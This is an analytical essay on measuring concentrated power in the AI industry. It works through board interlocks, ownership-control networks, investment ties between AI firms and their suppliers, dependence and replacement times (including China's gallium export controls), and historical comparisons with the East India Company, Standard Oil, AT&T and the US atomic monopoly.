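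A narrower count in the same report also has an error, because it counts some companies more than once. It lists 72 directorships in 47 companies for Morgan's partners, 46 in 37 for First National's senior officers, and 32 in 26 for National City's, then adds these up to 150 directorships in 110 companies. J. P. Morgan and First National's George F. Baker both sat on the boards of the New York Central and the Pullman Company, so there must have been fewer than 110 separate companies.

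The committee's best evidence was the bankers' joint purchases of securities. In the ten years before 1908, National City joined Morgan's firm in only one. Morgan's firm then bought a large block of National City's shares, and J. P. Morgan Jr. joined its board. Within about four years, the two firms and First National had taken part in 67 joint purchases, worth more than $1 billion. Some of the increase may be due to poor records, since several banks did not report their deals before 1908. Even so, the joint purchases increased at about the same time as the ties between the banks, which is much better evidence of a group than a count of board seats.

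In *Other People's Money*, the lawyer Louis Brandeis drew on the investigation to attack interlocks. He distinguished interlocks between rivals, which tend to suppress competition, from interlocks between companies that deal with each other, which tend to produce disloyalty because "no man can serve two masters". Congress acted against interlocking directorates in the Clayton Act of 1914, as DocsTeach recounts. Many ties in AI today are of Brandeis's second kind, between suppliers and customers, although they are usually investments rather than shared directors.

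### Chains of ownership

Counting directors misses chains of ownership, in which one company owns a second that owns a third. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) traced these chains for 43,060 transnational corporations in a 2007 database. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders, linked by a million ownership ties.

To get from ownership to control, they used a threshold. A shareholder with more than half of a company controls all of it, and the other shareholders control none. If X owns 60% of Y, and Y owns 60% of Z, then X has a claim on 36% of Z's value but controls the whole of Z. A holder's total control is the value of everything it controls, directly or through others:

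cᵢ = Σ Cᵢⱼvⱼ + Σ Cᵢⱼcⱼ

Here Cᵢⱼ is holder *i*'s control over company *j*, on a scale from 0 to 1; vⱼ is the company's value, measured by its revenue; and cⱼ is the value that *j* controls in turn. Vitali and colleagues also corrected for companies that own shares in one another, because the formula would otherwise count the same value repeatedly.

"The Network of Global Corporate Control" (2011) found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the value of all transnational corporations. A group of 147 corporations, closely connected by shareholdings in one another, held nearly 40% of that control. Three quarters of the companies in this core were financial intermediaries.

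Critics mainly question whether control can be inferred from shareholdings. Banks and fund managers often hold shares for their customers, and many do not want to run the companies. Vitali and colleagues acknowledged this argument but cited evidence that financial institutions do sometimes exert control. Their results held under two other rules for inferring control from ownership. That is reassuring about the choice of threshold, but all three rules start from shareholdings, so they would all be wrong if fund managers did not use their influence. Vitali and colleagues also said that nobody had yet shown or ruled out that the core had ever acted as a bloc.

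*Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) uses an alternative, the Network Power Index, which builds on the Shapley-Shubik index. It simulates how shareholders might form a controlling coalition in each company, credits the pivotal shareholder with control, and passes that control down the ownership chain. The index is an improvement where no shareholder has a majority, but it still assumes that shareholders would use their votes.

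Neither method works for AI companies if the data cover only ownership. Elon Musk can choose SpaceX's directors and the OpenAI Foundation can choose OpenAI's, but the threshold rule would not count either as having control, because Musk has only a minority claim on SpaceX's profits and the foundation has only a minority stake in OpenAI. An assessor should enter votes and appointment rights instead of profit shares wherever the two differ.

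### Investment among AI companies

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, published a count of ties among AI companies in October 2026. Its economists examined 1,246 companies and found 972 investment relationships between them from 2021 to 2025, according to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* reports that 55.2% of the investment AI companies received, by value, came from other AI companies. Deals between companies that also traded with each other made up about 16% of deals by number but 46.4% by value.

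Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* reports that the investor was a computing or infrastructure company in 73% of these overlapping relationships, and that in 64% a company had invested in its own customer.

The 46.4% figure probably overstates how much money passed between trading partners, because the study counts whole funding rounds. If a chip supplier put $1 billion into a $10 billion round, all $10 billion would count. The study also counts a round if the investor and the recipient traded at any point in the five years, even long after the investment.

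A better test of whether AI is unusual is the share of supplier-customer relationships that also involve financing. Boursorama puts this share at 15.2% for computing and related infrastructure, while in a large sample of American companies only 3.3% of supplier-customer relationships involved a stake in the trading partner. The definitions may not match exactly, but that alone is unlikely to explain a more than fourfold difference.

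Some of the largest ties join frontier developers to the companies that supply them:

| Investor | Developer | Investment | What the developer agreed or was expected to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion announced in February 2026; $15 billion at first, the rest on conditions | $100 billion more of Amazon's cloud services over eight years |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% stake, valued at $135 billion in October 2025 | $250 billion more of Microsoft's cloud services |
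| Microsoft and Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion | $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud capacity |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, in a letter of intent of September 2025 | Nvidia systems drawing up to 10 gigawatts |
| Nvidia | xAI | Part of a $20 billion round in 2025 | Nvidia chips |

The amounts are not comparable. The first four rows of the investment column add up to about $300 billion, but that total includes the estimated value of a stake, which is not new money, and a nonbinding plan between two companies. Semafor's *Circular investment deals by major AI companies spark ‘bubble’ fears* (2025) said Nvidia had backed OpenAI with up to $100 billion. A year later, Flash.gr's *Keiretsu* said the companies had never completed that investment and cited reports of a new one worth $30 billion. A map based on 2025 headlines would have shown this tie at more than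 three times the newly reported amount.

Data on which companies are tied to each other are more reliable than data on the amounts. Nvidia has invested in three rival developers, and Amazon and Microsoft each have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A supplier sees how quickly each customer uses its products, so it can judge that customer's growth better than an outside lender can, and a supplier to several rivals can compare them. This information is a base of power in Dahl's sense, but these deals are not evidence that any investor has used it to change how a developer trains or releases a model.

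Investment can also give the developer influence over its investor. If a developer failed, a supplier that owned part of it would lose the value of its stake and a large customer. *The AI investment race*, a BIS study of circular equity ties, finds that one company's failure can spread, especially in a more concentrated network. A supplier with that much at risk may find it hard to refuse better terms to a struggling developer.

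### Research and its funding

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, while universities remained the largest source of highly cited research. The share of models shows who can afford to build them, but an assessor has to look at co-authors, jobs and grants to see how far companies are also involved in academic work.

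Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson counted some of these ties in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023). The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one author from industry rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Over a similar period, the share of new AI PhDs who took jobs in industry rose from 21% to about 70%. Both series end before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and neither shows what the connection involved. For example, a paper counts the same whether a company directed the project or lent one engineer.

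In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the funding of AI faculty at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. The European AI & Society Fund's *AI & Market Power* argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google shape start-ups through venture investment, and that cloud credits, a form of funding in kind, make customers more dependent on these companies. The fund supports groups that campaign on AI and openly wants governments to intervene, so its conclusions need checking against the contracts.

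A grant is weak evidence of influence because companies may choose researchers who already agree with them. A stronger design would compare researchers who won a company's grant with applicants who narrowly missed one, tracking what both groups published before and after the award decision. If the winners later wrote less about the company's risks than the other applicants, the difference would be an estimate of Dahl's *M*.

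### Moves between laboratories and government

People carry knowledge and friendships from one employer to the next. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's then chief product officer.

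These well-known cases don't show how common such moves are. To find out, an assessor could list every senior official with authority over frontier models in a given period and record where each worked in the five years before and after holding office. If 12 out of 60 had worked for a frontier developer, the rate would be 20%. That rate would be easier to interpret alongside the equivalent rate for officials who regulate banks or medicines.

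Even a high rate would have two plausible explanations. An agency that tests frontier models needs people who know how developers build them, and most of those people have worked for a developer. But officials who hope for a job at a developer may treat it leniently. To separate the two explanations, researchers could check whether officials stepped aside from decisions about a former employer, and whether those who later joined a developer had treated it more leniently than their colleagues did.

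### Ties that mislead and ties that are missing

Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. That tie would be one of the strongest on any map of the industry, and an assessor would probably put the two companies in the same group. Yet a warning from Amazon reportedly led to the June order against Anthropic's models. The tie may even have made the warning more likely, if Amazon's researchers were studying the models because the company had a stake in Anthropic.

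Connections to officials can also have very little effect. In October 2026, Anthropic was in court against the Department of War even though it had a former Federal Reserve chairman among its trustees. A tie shows that two parties could exchange money, advice or information. Finding out whether they did, and whether it changed anything, requires the kind of evidence used to trace a decision.

Missing ties are harder to deal with, because nothing on the map shows that they are missing. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to the BIS, companies often disclose little about the terms of circular financing deals. The Bank of England described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in a financial stability report covered by Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. The Pujo Committee also lacked information, because it could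 not get access to the national banks' books, and it had to submit its findings without finishing the inquiry.

One unpublished contract can change which organisation is the main broker. Suppose the cloud company in the example with nine organisations also has such a contract with the ministry. The laboratories and the ministry can then reach each other without the policy institute, so the institute joins only 12 pairs instead of 20. The cloud company still joins 18, so it is now the main broker as well as the organisation with the most ties. An assessor can test for this by adding each plausible missing tie in turn and recalculating, and should call an organisation the main broker only if it still joins the most pairs in nearly all of these versions.

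## Measuring who depends on whom

A network map represents a contract between a laboratory and a cloud company as a single line, which doesn't show which of them could more easily do without the other. This difference in dependence is itself a source of power. A company can coerce a partner that needs what it supplies if it can do without that partner.

The economist Albert Hirschman developed this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), drawing on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany bought about 59% of Bulgaria's exports, but these made up only about 1.5% of Germany's imports. Ending the trade would have severely harmed Bulgaria but only inconvenienced Germany, so Germany had influence over Bulgaria for as long as the trade continued. Eichengreen recalls in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* that other economists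 hardly ever cited the book, though its ideas have since come back into use.

### Replacement time

Bulgaria's weakness came partly from the size of Germany's share and partly from the difficulty of finding other buyers. An assessor therefore needs to ask several questions about any pair of actors, first in one direction and then in the other:

1. What does each supply to the other? A laboratory pays its cloud company rent, for example, but may also give it a model to resell.
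2. What share of the other's need does that supply meet?
3. How long would it take to replace, at what cost, and how long would existing stocks last?
4. Who has the legal right to stop it?
5. What would stopping it cost the side that did so?

Suppose a company that builds data centres buys 90% of its cables from one supplier and 30% of its transformers from another. It could replace the cables in a month, but new transformers would take three years. Multiplying the share by the replacement time gives a rough measure of the supply at risk.

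| | Cable supplier | Transformer supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the builder's need | 90% | 30% |
| Time to replace | 1 month | 36 months |
| Supply lost | 0.9 months' worth | 10.8 months' worth |
| Loss if the builder has a month's stock | None | 9.8 months' worth |

The cable supplier contributes 8,100 points to the HHI for cables, while the transformer supplier contributes 900 to the HHI for transformers. Yet only the transformer supplier can do the builder serious harm. If a chokepoint is something that others need and cannot replace soon enough, the transformers may be one, but the cables are not.

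The calculation assumes the replacement arrives all at once. If the builder could replace the missing transformers at an even pace over the three years, it would lose half as much, or 5.4 months' worth of transformers before drawing on its stock. The calculation can also understate the damage. A builder short of 30% of its transformers can still finish some data centres, but a factory that runs out of one essential mineral may be unable to finish any chips.

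The builder might still be protected, depending on the answers to the last two questions. The transformer supplier may have signed a contract with heavy penalties, or it may sell most of its output to the builder. In either case, a threat to stop supply is hard to believe if carrying it out would bankrupt the supplier.

### Gallium

Economists often look for a supplier's power in its prices, but Akimitsu shows why this fails for many of the minerals in AI hardware. If a manufacturer uses the same amount of an input as before, then:

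rise in the product's cost = the input's share of that cost × rise in the input's price

If an input makes up 30% of a product's cost, a price ten times higher raises the product's cost by 270%. If the input makes up 0.01%, the same increase adds only 0.09%. Gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, is a negligible part of a chip's cost. A manufacturer could pay almost any price for it but could not make parts that need it if the supply were cut off, so the threat is the loss of supply.

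China produces nearly all the world's primary gallium and has tested the power this gives it. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, both metals used in semiconductors. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States in retaliation for American restrictions on chips.

China suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. On 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027, a few weeks after the truce is due to expire. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser, who points out that the general licensing requirements remain. A ban on exports to American military users also remains, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. An assessor who recorded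 only that China had lifted its ban would miss both restrictions.

The two metals cost nine to ten times as much in September 2026 as in 2023, according to Kitco's *Niche metals test West's resilience to Chinese export curbs* (2026), even though China had suspended the ban ten months earlier. Licensing may have kept supplies short, but demand also rose, partly because of AI and fibre-optic networks, and we can't tell from the price how much each contributed. Makers of infrared optics, which use germanium, struggled most. One told Reuters that many customers would pay current prices, but "the issue here is the availability of supply", as we would expect from Akimitsu's argument.

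Stopping exports would cost China little in lost sales, because the world produces less than 1,000 tonnes of primary gallium a year. The harm to frontier AI is harder to estimate. The processors that train models are made mainly of silicon, while gallium compounds are used in power electronics, radio equipment and some optical parts. An assessor should find out which parts of a data centre would run short, how much stock their makers hold, and whether another material could replace gallium. Indium phosphide, for instance, is already replacing gallium arsenide in some semiconductors.

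It is also unclear what China has gained. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China's export controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. But those controls also covered rare earths, so we cannot credit the concession to gallium alone. The power to cut off gallium also did not stop the US Commerce Department from issuing its November rule on chips for foreign data centres, days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China threatened countermeasures but still extended its suspension of the minerals ban, perhaps to keep the ban in reserve for January.

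### Network hubs

Some dependence comes from a shared network rather than a single supplier. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, studied networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can collect information from the traffic (the panopticon effect) or deny others access (the chokepoint effect).

To use a hub against others, a state needs the hub to be within reach of its laws and institutions that can give the orders. In banking, the United States and its allies could watch and cut off users of SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers. The European Union had fragmented financial regulation and could do the same only if its member states agreed unanimously. On the internet, the United States could collect information from American companies but had no agency that could make them shut out other countries.

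The June 2026 export-control order suggests that the United States may now have such an institution for AI models, if the courts accept that remote use counts as an export. The panopticon effect may be easier to achieve, because American law already allows investigators to demand data that American companies store abroad. That data could include what foreign businesses and officials have asked a model.

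### Where compute is, who owns it and whose law applies

Governments that worry about depending on foreign AI often try to have more data centres built at home. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) notes that India's data-centre policy and the European Commission's AI plan both emphasise this. But a chip's location only partly determines who can stop its use.

| What to record | Who has power | What they could do |
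|---|---|---|
| Location | The state where the data centre stands | Cut off electricity, inspect or seize the machines |
| Ownership and operation | The company that owns or runs the chips | Refuse a customer, or give the capacity to another |
| Legal jurisdiction | The operator's home state, and any state whose export rules cover the chips | Order the operator to stop or hand over records, or block replacement chips |

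*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. Investment is a rough proxy for compute, but the estimate suggests that American law could reach a large part of the world's data centres through their operators. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a census that sorted countries into a "Compute North" with enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" with the capacity for neither. The census counted chips by location, so a country could belong to the Compute North and control very few of the chips it hosts.

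Suppose a country uses 100 units of compute. Eighty are on its own soil, but domestic companies own and run only 30 of those, all on American-designed chips. American companies run the other 70 units. If the US government ordered them to stop serving the country, it would lose all 70 at once. If the US government only stopped chip sales to the country, it would lose nothing at first. Its domestic companies might then lose six units a year if they normally replaced a fifth of their chips annually. A ban on cloud services would therefore take effect much faster than a ban on chip sales and give the country much less time to find alternatives.

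### Laboratories and cloud companies

The balance between a laboratory and its cloud provider can change with the market. Suppose a laboratory rents half its compute from one cloud company and provides 10% of that company's revenue.

| | Chips are scarce | Chips are plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the laboratory to find other compute | 9 months | 1 month |
| Laboratory's loss if they part | 4.5 months' compute | 0.5 months' compute |
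| Time for the cloud company to find another tenant | 1 month | 12 months |
| Cloud company's loss if they part | 0.1 months' revenue | 1.2 months' revenue |

When chips are scarce, the laboratory has far more to lose than the cloud company, which can use that to demand better terms. The cloud company has more to lose when chips are plentiful, so an assessor who measured the relationship during a shortage could easily mistake a temporary advantage for a permanent one.

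Google might lose less by ending its arrangement with Anthropic than a company that only rents out chips would, because Google's own laboratory could use the compute. But Google also owns a stake in Anthropic, which increases what it would lose.

The time one customer would need to replace a provider can also understate how long it would take if several had to switch at once. One laboratory might find another provider in a month, but five looking at the same time might wait years for someone to build enough data centres.

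### States and chip suppliers

No other country could quickly replace Taiwan's output of the most advanced chips. But Taiwan's factories need ASML's lithography machines and chip-design software, 74% of which comes from three companies, according to Akimitsu. Each supplier in this chain can stop the companies that depend on it, although most would damage their own business by doing so. If ASML stopped selling machines, the factories could keep using the ones they have, at least while spare parts lasted, but if the factories stopped, their customers would begin to run short as soon as stocks ran out.

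Simulations offer some evidence about what would happen if the chip supply were disrupted. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games in which players played governments and AI companies. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. The games are weak evidence about the size of the delay, because their designers had to decide in advance how much a lost supply would slow progress.

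### Militaries that use commercial models

A military may depend on an AI developer in two ways. If it uses the model through the developer's own service, the developer can cut off its access at once. If the model runs on machines the military controls, it will keep working after a dispute, but the military will stop receiving improvements and may soon fall behind.

The US government's dispute with Anthropic gives a rough estimate of how long it takes to replace an AI model. When Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced the break in February 2026, they gave the Department of War up to six months to stop using Claude. If Claude had been doing half of the Department's AI work, it could have lost up to three months' worth of AI work in an immediate withdrawal. But the six-month limit may reflect politics as much as engineering. Staff have to test the new model, connect it to existing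 software and learn where it fails, and some of that work may continue after the deadline.

The Department's agreements with seven other companies should make it easier to replace any one of them, but a signed contract does not show that a second model can do the same job. A better test would be regular drills in which a unit switches to another supplier's model and records how long it takes to return to normal.

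A developer's legal right to withdraw may also be weaker than its contract suggests, as Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act showed. If a government can force a company to keep supplying it, the government's need for the product gives the company little leverage.

### Governments that need investment

Governments also depend on AI companies for growth and jobs. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in market economies because officials need companies to invest but cannot order them to. Officials therefore have reason to avoid policies that would discourage investment, even if no company asks them to. Crenson's account of U.S. Steel's influence in Gary is similar.

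The largest American technology companies plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so states may have a strong incentive to accommodate them. A company choosing between five states for a data centre can threaten to go elsewhere, but that threat weakens once the data centre is built, because it cannot easily be moved. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Researchers could test it by comparing a state's tax relief and environmental rules before and after construction. If the state becomes stricter only once the company is committed, its earlier leniency was probably due in part to its need for investment.

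National security gives governments another reason to protect these companies. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that states tend to rely on powerful corporations rather than restrain them, because the corporations add to national power. The events of 2026 suggest that this protection has limits. The US government needed a frontier AI industry, but it could punish Anthropic because it had several developers to choose from. An assessor should therefore measure reliance on the industry separately from reliance on each company.

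Even a complete set of pairs would leave out what the political economist Susan Strange called structural power, the ability to shape the framework within which others have to act. In *States and Markets* (1988), she traced it to control over security, production, finance and knowledge. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies her theory to cloud platforms, technical standards and the finance behind AI. Nvidia's CUDA software is a plausible example. Programmers learn it because most AI code already uses it, which gives the next laboratory a reason to buy Nvidia's chips before any negotiation begins. Measuring the time needed to rewrite that code would capture some of this power, but not Nvidia's influence over what programmers learn.

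### Mutual dependence and the search for substitutes

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected global networks to make countries depend on one another, and the inequalities between them to shrink over time. If they were right, few threats to cut off supply would be worth making. Farrell and Newman reply that networks tend to concentrate around hubs that users find hard to leave. Mutual dependence still restrains both sides when each would suffer badly from a cutoff, so an assessor should report each side's loss as well as the difference between them. The difference is zero whether two countries would each lose a week of chip production or a year, but they have much more reason for restraint if they would lose a year.

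Farrell and Newman accept that using a chokepoint encourages others to avoid it. After the United States decided in 2018 to cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, China's government appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman think America's allies pose a greater risk to its power over networks than its rivals do, because the allies control important hubs or could build alternatives.

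Gallium shows how slow this process can be. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, from which producers can recover gallium, but they recover almost no gallium. Recovering more would require extra equipment at existing plants, but no new mines. Akimitsu explains that the main obstacle is commercial. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared, and investors fear this could happen again.

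Buyers can shorten the wait by committing to purchases in advance. The Greek company Metlen plans to start producing gallium in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028, enough to meet current European demand. But European customers have been reluctant to sign long-term contracts, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026), and an American technology company has already bought about a quarter of the planned output.

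Kitco reports that eight announced projects could raise gallium production capacity outside China from about 5 tonnes a year to 386 by 2030. The rest of the world would still need China for about 65% of its gallium at that point, seven years after the first export controls.

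## Comparing with past concentrations of power

Market shares, voting indices and network maps describe power at one date, and replacement times cover only the next few years. Historians can follow a concentration of power from beginning to end, even if it lasted a century. They can see how its holders turned one kind of power into another, how long they kept it, and who held power after a court or parliament intervened. Frontier AI is too new for anyone to observe most of this directly, so an assessor has to look for evidence in older cases.

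### Choosing cases before knowing how they ended

Famous monopolies are a poor sample because people remember the ones that lasted or ended dramatically. Barbara Geddes warned about this kind of selection in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Many scholars believed that repressing trade unions had helped Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore grow quickly, but Geddes found little connection between repression and growth across a wider set of developing countries.

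To tell whether government backing helps concentrations of power last, a historian also has to count the ones that collapsed. Suppose 10 concentrations lasted more than 50 years, and 8 of them had a government's backing. If 30 others collapsed sooner, and 24 of those also had backing, then concentrations with backing were no more likely to last than those without. In both groups, 25% lasted (8 of 32 with backing and 2 of 8 without).

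A comparison that avoids this mistake has four steps:

1. Define the class of cases before looking at how they ended, for example every company that a European state chartered to trade with Asia.
2. Include concentrations that dissolved early or never formed. The French East India Company belongs in that class, although it lost its monopoly in 1769 and never ruled anything like Bengal. A study of oil should include the South Improvement Company, an 1871 scheme to share out oil traffic among railways and favour certain refiners, which never took effect.
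3. Ask the same questions about each case. Alexander George and Andrew Bennett call this "structured, focused comparison" in *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences* (2005).
4. Write down which differences from AI would break the comparison before drawing any lesson from it.

The table includes only well-known cases in which the concentration of power ended at least in part, so it can illustrate how concentrated power changes hands but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

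| | East India Company | Standard Oil | AT&T | US atomic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base of power | Right to collect Bengal's taxes, from 1765 | Up to 90% of US oil refining | Telephone network, patents and factories | Legal monopoly on fissile material |
| Conversion | Taxes paid for an army, which won more land to tax | Size brought cheaper transport, which weakened rivals | Usefulness to the military brought political protection | Military choices shaped a civilian industry |
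| Checks | Parliament, and the Company's own soldiers | Courts, new oil fields and new rivals | Regulators, courts and new rivals | Congress and foreign governments |
| Duration | 93 years | About 30 years | 71 years from its 1913 settlement with the government | 8 years for reactors, 18 for fuel; weapons continue |
| Formal ending | Crown rule, 1858 | Break-up, 1911 | Division, 1984 | Private reactors allowed, 1954 |
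| Difference from AI that could break the comparison | It needed a huge human army | Nobody could copy oil, but rivals can copy some of a model's abilities | Few customers could choose another network | The state owned the technology from the start |

### The East India Company

The English East India Company was a trading company with a royal charter. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, then one of the richest regions in the world. The political scientist Swati Srivastava, writing in ProMarket in 2022, drew on the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders. She found that after the conquest of Bengal they came to see the power to rule as their own right, no longer as something the Crown had lent them. A voyage to India took about five months, so officials there could start a war before London could object.

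English traders had about a third of Asian trade in 1780, by Srivastava's figures. That share would add only about 1,100 points to an HHI, yet the East India Company had by then been taxing Bengal for 15 years. Market share became an even more misleading measure of the Company's power after 1833, when the Company stopped trading but continued to govern much of India for another 25 years.

The Company also turned its wealth into influence in London. According to the historian William Dalrymple, in DT Next's *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled* (2026), about 40% of members of Parliament held its shares. The Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda says that almost a quarter of members held shares or were paid by the Company in the 1770s. Mukunda's figure is lower even though it covers a broader group, so the two can't both be right for the same years. An assessor who wanted to use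 either figure would have to check the Company's share registers against lists of members.

When the Company ran short of money, Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and began to supervise it. A 1784 law put ministers in charge of its political decisions. Even so, its rule in India ended only after a rebellion that began among its Indian soldiers in 1857.

The Crown then took over the army and the government of India in 1858. Indian taxpayers kept paying the Company's shareholders a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% until 1874, and Dalrymple notes that Britain's economic exploitation of India continued much as before. The takeover removed a private company's power over British politics, but it did not give Indians control over who ruled them. An assessor who recorded 1858 simply as the end of the concentration would miss that continued lack of control.

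### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil had up to 90% of American refining capacity in the late nineteenth century. Historians and economists still disagree about how it gained that share. In *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (1996), Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued that Standard policed a cartel among the railways, which in return charged Standard's rivals more. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, which is sceptical of antitrust law in general, replies that railways gave discounts to many large shippers, and that Rockefeller was a leading refiner before he received any. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that is already large can bargain for terms that make it larger.

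An early attempt to break up Standard Oil largely failed. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled against the Standard Oil Trust in 1892, and its trustees offered to exchange trust certificates for shares in twenty separate companies. The last chapter of Ida Tarbell's history of the company, which appears as Observatory's *Chapter 18*, explains why small holders refused. By 1897 it took 194½ certificates, worth about $66,000, to get one whole share in each company. A holder of 25 certificates would have received only fractional shares, which paid no dividends, while the certificates still paid well.

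The US Supreme Court ordered a more thorough break-up in 1911. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, 33 affiliates had to separate from the parent, leaving 34 companies. Standard's share of refining had already fallen below 70% as new oil fields opened and competitors such as Texaco and Gulf grew.

If Standard Oil's market share was exactly 70%, it alone would have added 4,900 points to the HHI. Splitting that share equally among 34 companies would have cut the contribution to 144. But every shareholder in the old parent received shares in the new companies, so the same people owned them all. If companies with the same controlling owners were counted as one, the contribution would still have been 4,900.

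The Federal Trade Commission (1917) found that this common ownership still mattered six years later. A fairly small group held most of the shares in each company, and the companies had divided the country into territories and did not compete with one another. A national index would not have shown those territories either, because a driver in one of them could face a dominant seller even if 34 companies shared the national market equally.

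After Standard Oil was broken up, Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. The Cato Institute takes this as evidence that the break-up failed, but it reports that researchers tested several explanations for the gain and found support for none. It also describes one clear benefit of the break-up. Standard's headquarters had rejected a chemist's plan for a new process that more than doubled the gasoline from each barrel of crude, and the chemist got permission only once Standard Oil of Indiana was independent.

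Over the following decades, Standard Oil's successors moved into one another's territories and began to compete. An assessor would therefore have judged the break-up a failure in 1917 but a partial success in 1950. Some of the successors later merged again, including the two that formed ExxonMobil, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*.

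### AT&T

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, ran most American telephones for much of the twentieth century. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), by the economists Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer, puts the Bell System's share of local telephone facilities at 85% in 1956, which gives an HHI of at least 7,225. This understates the concentration most households faced, because they had only one telephone company to choose from.

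The share also would not have reflected AT&T's political protection. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which made its equipment. The armed forces relied on AT&T's research, and in 1953 the Defense Secretary wrote to the Justice Department urging it not to break up the company. A congressional inquiry later found that AT&T had helped write the letter. In a January 1956 settlement, AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of other industries and to license its 7,820 existing patents, nearly all free of charge. Reis's argument that states protect companies that add to national power fits AT&T in the 1950s better than Anthropic in 2026.

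Watzinger and colleagues compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents the settlement did not cover. Free licences led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telephone equipment. Bell still bought its telephone equipment from its own factory, so a newcomer with a free licence had almost nobody to sell to.

The government sued again in 1974. Under a second settlement, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984 and kept long-distance calls, research and manufacturing. Its share of the long-distance market fell from about 90% to below 60% within ten years. The local companies became seven regional ones. If these had been equal in size and had no rivals, the national HHI would have been about 1,430. But most households could get local service from only one of them. By the end of 2006, mergers had reduced the seven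 to three, and one of these had bought AT&T and taken its name.

### The US monopoly on atomic energy

In this case the government had the monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material in the United States and of the plants that produced it. The law also made information about the technology secret by default, no matter who discovered it.

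An index of ownership would have been accurate at 10,000, but it would have left out the contractors who did the work. General Electric ran the reactors at Hanford and Union Carbide ran the plants at Oak Ridge, so the companies had much of the practical knowledge before the law let them own a reactor.

Shares of weapons would also have been a misleading measure of power between countries. In 1950, a year after its first atomic test, the Soviet Union had about five warheads and the United States about 300. The HHI had fallen only from 10,000 to about 9,680, but the first few Soviet weapons changed more than the next hundred American ones did, because the American government could no longer plan on being the only one with a bomb.

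Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl's *Atoms for Peace and War* (1989) describes how President Eisenhower's government opened the nuclear industry to private companies. A 1954 act of Congress let them own reactors under licence, but this alone brought little investment, partly because insurers would not cover a serious accident. Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957 and let companies own nuclear fuel from 1964. General Electric and Westinghouse, which had both worked on the government's programme, then became the leading suppliers, while the state kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

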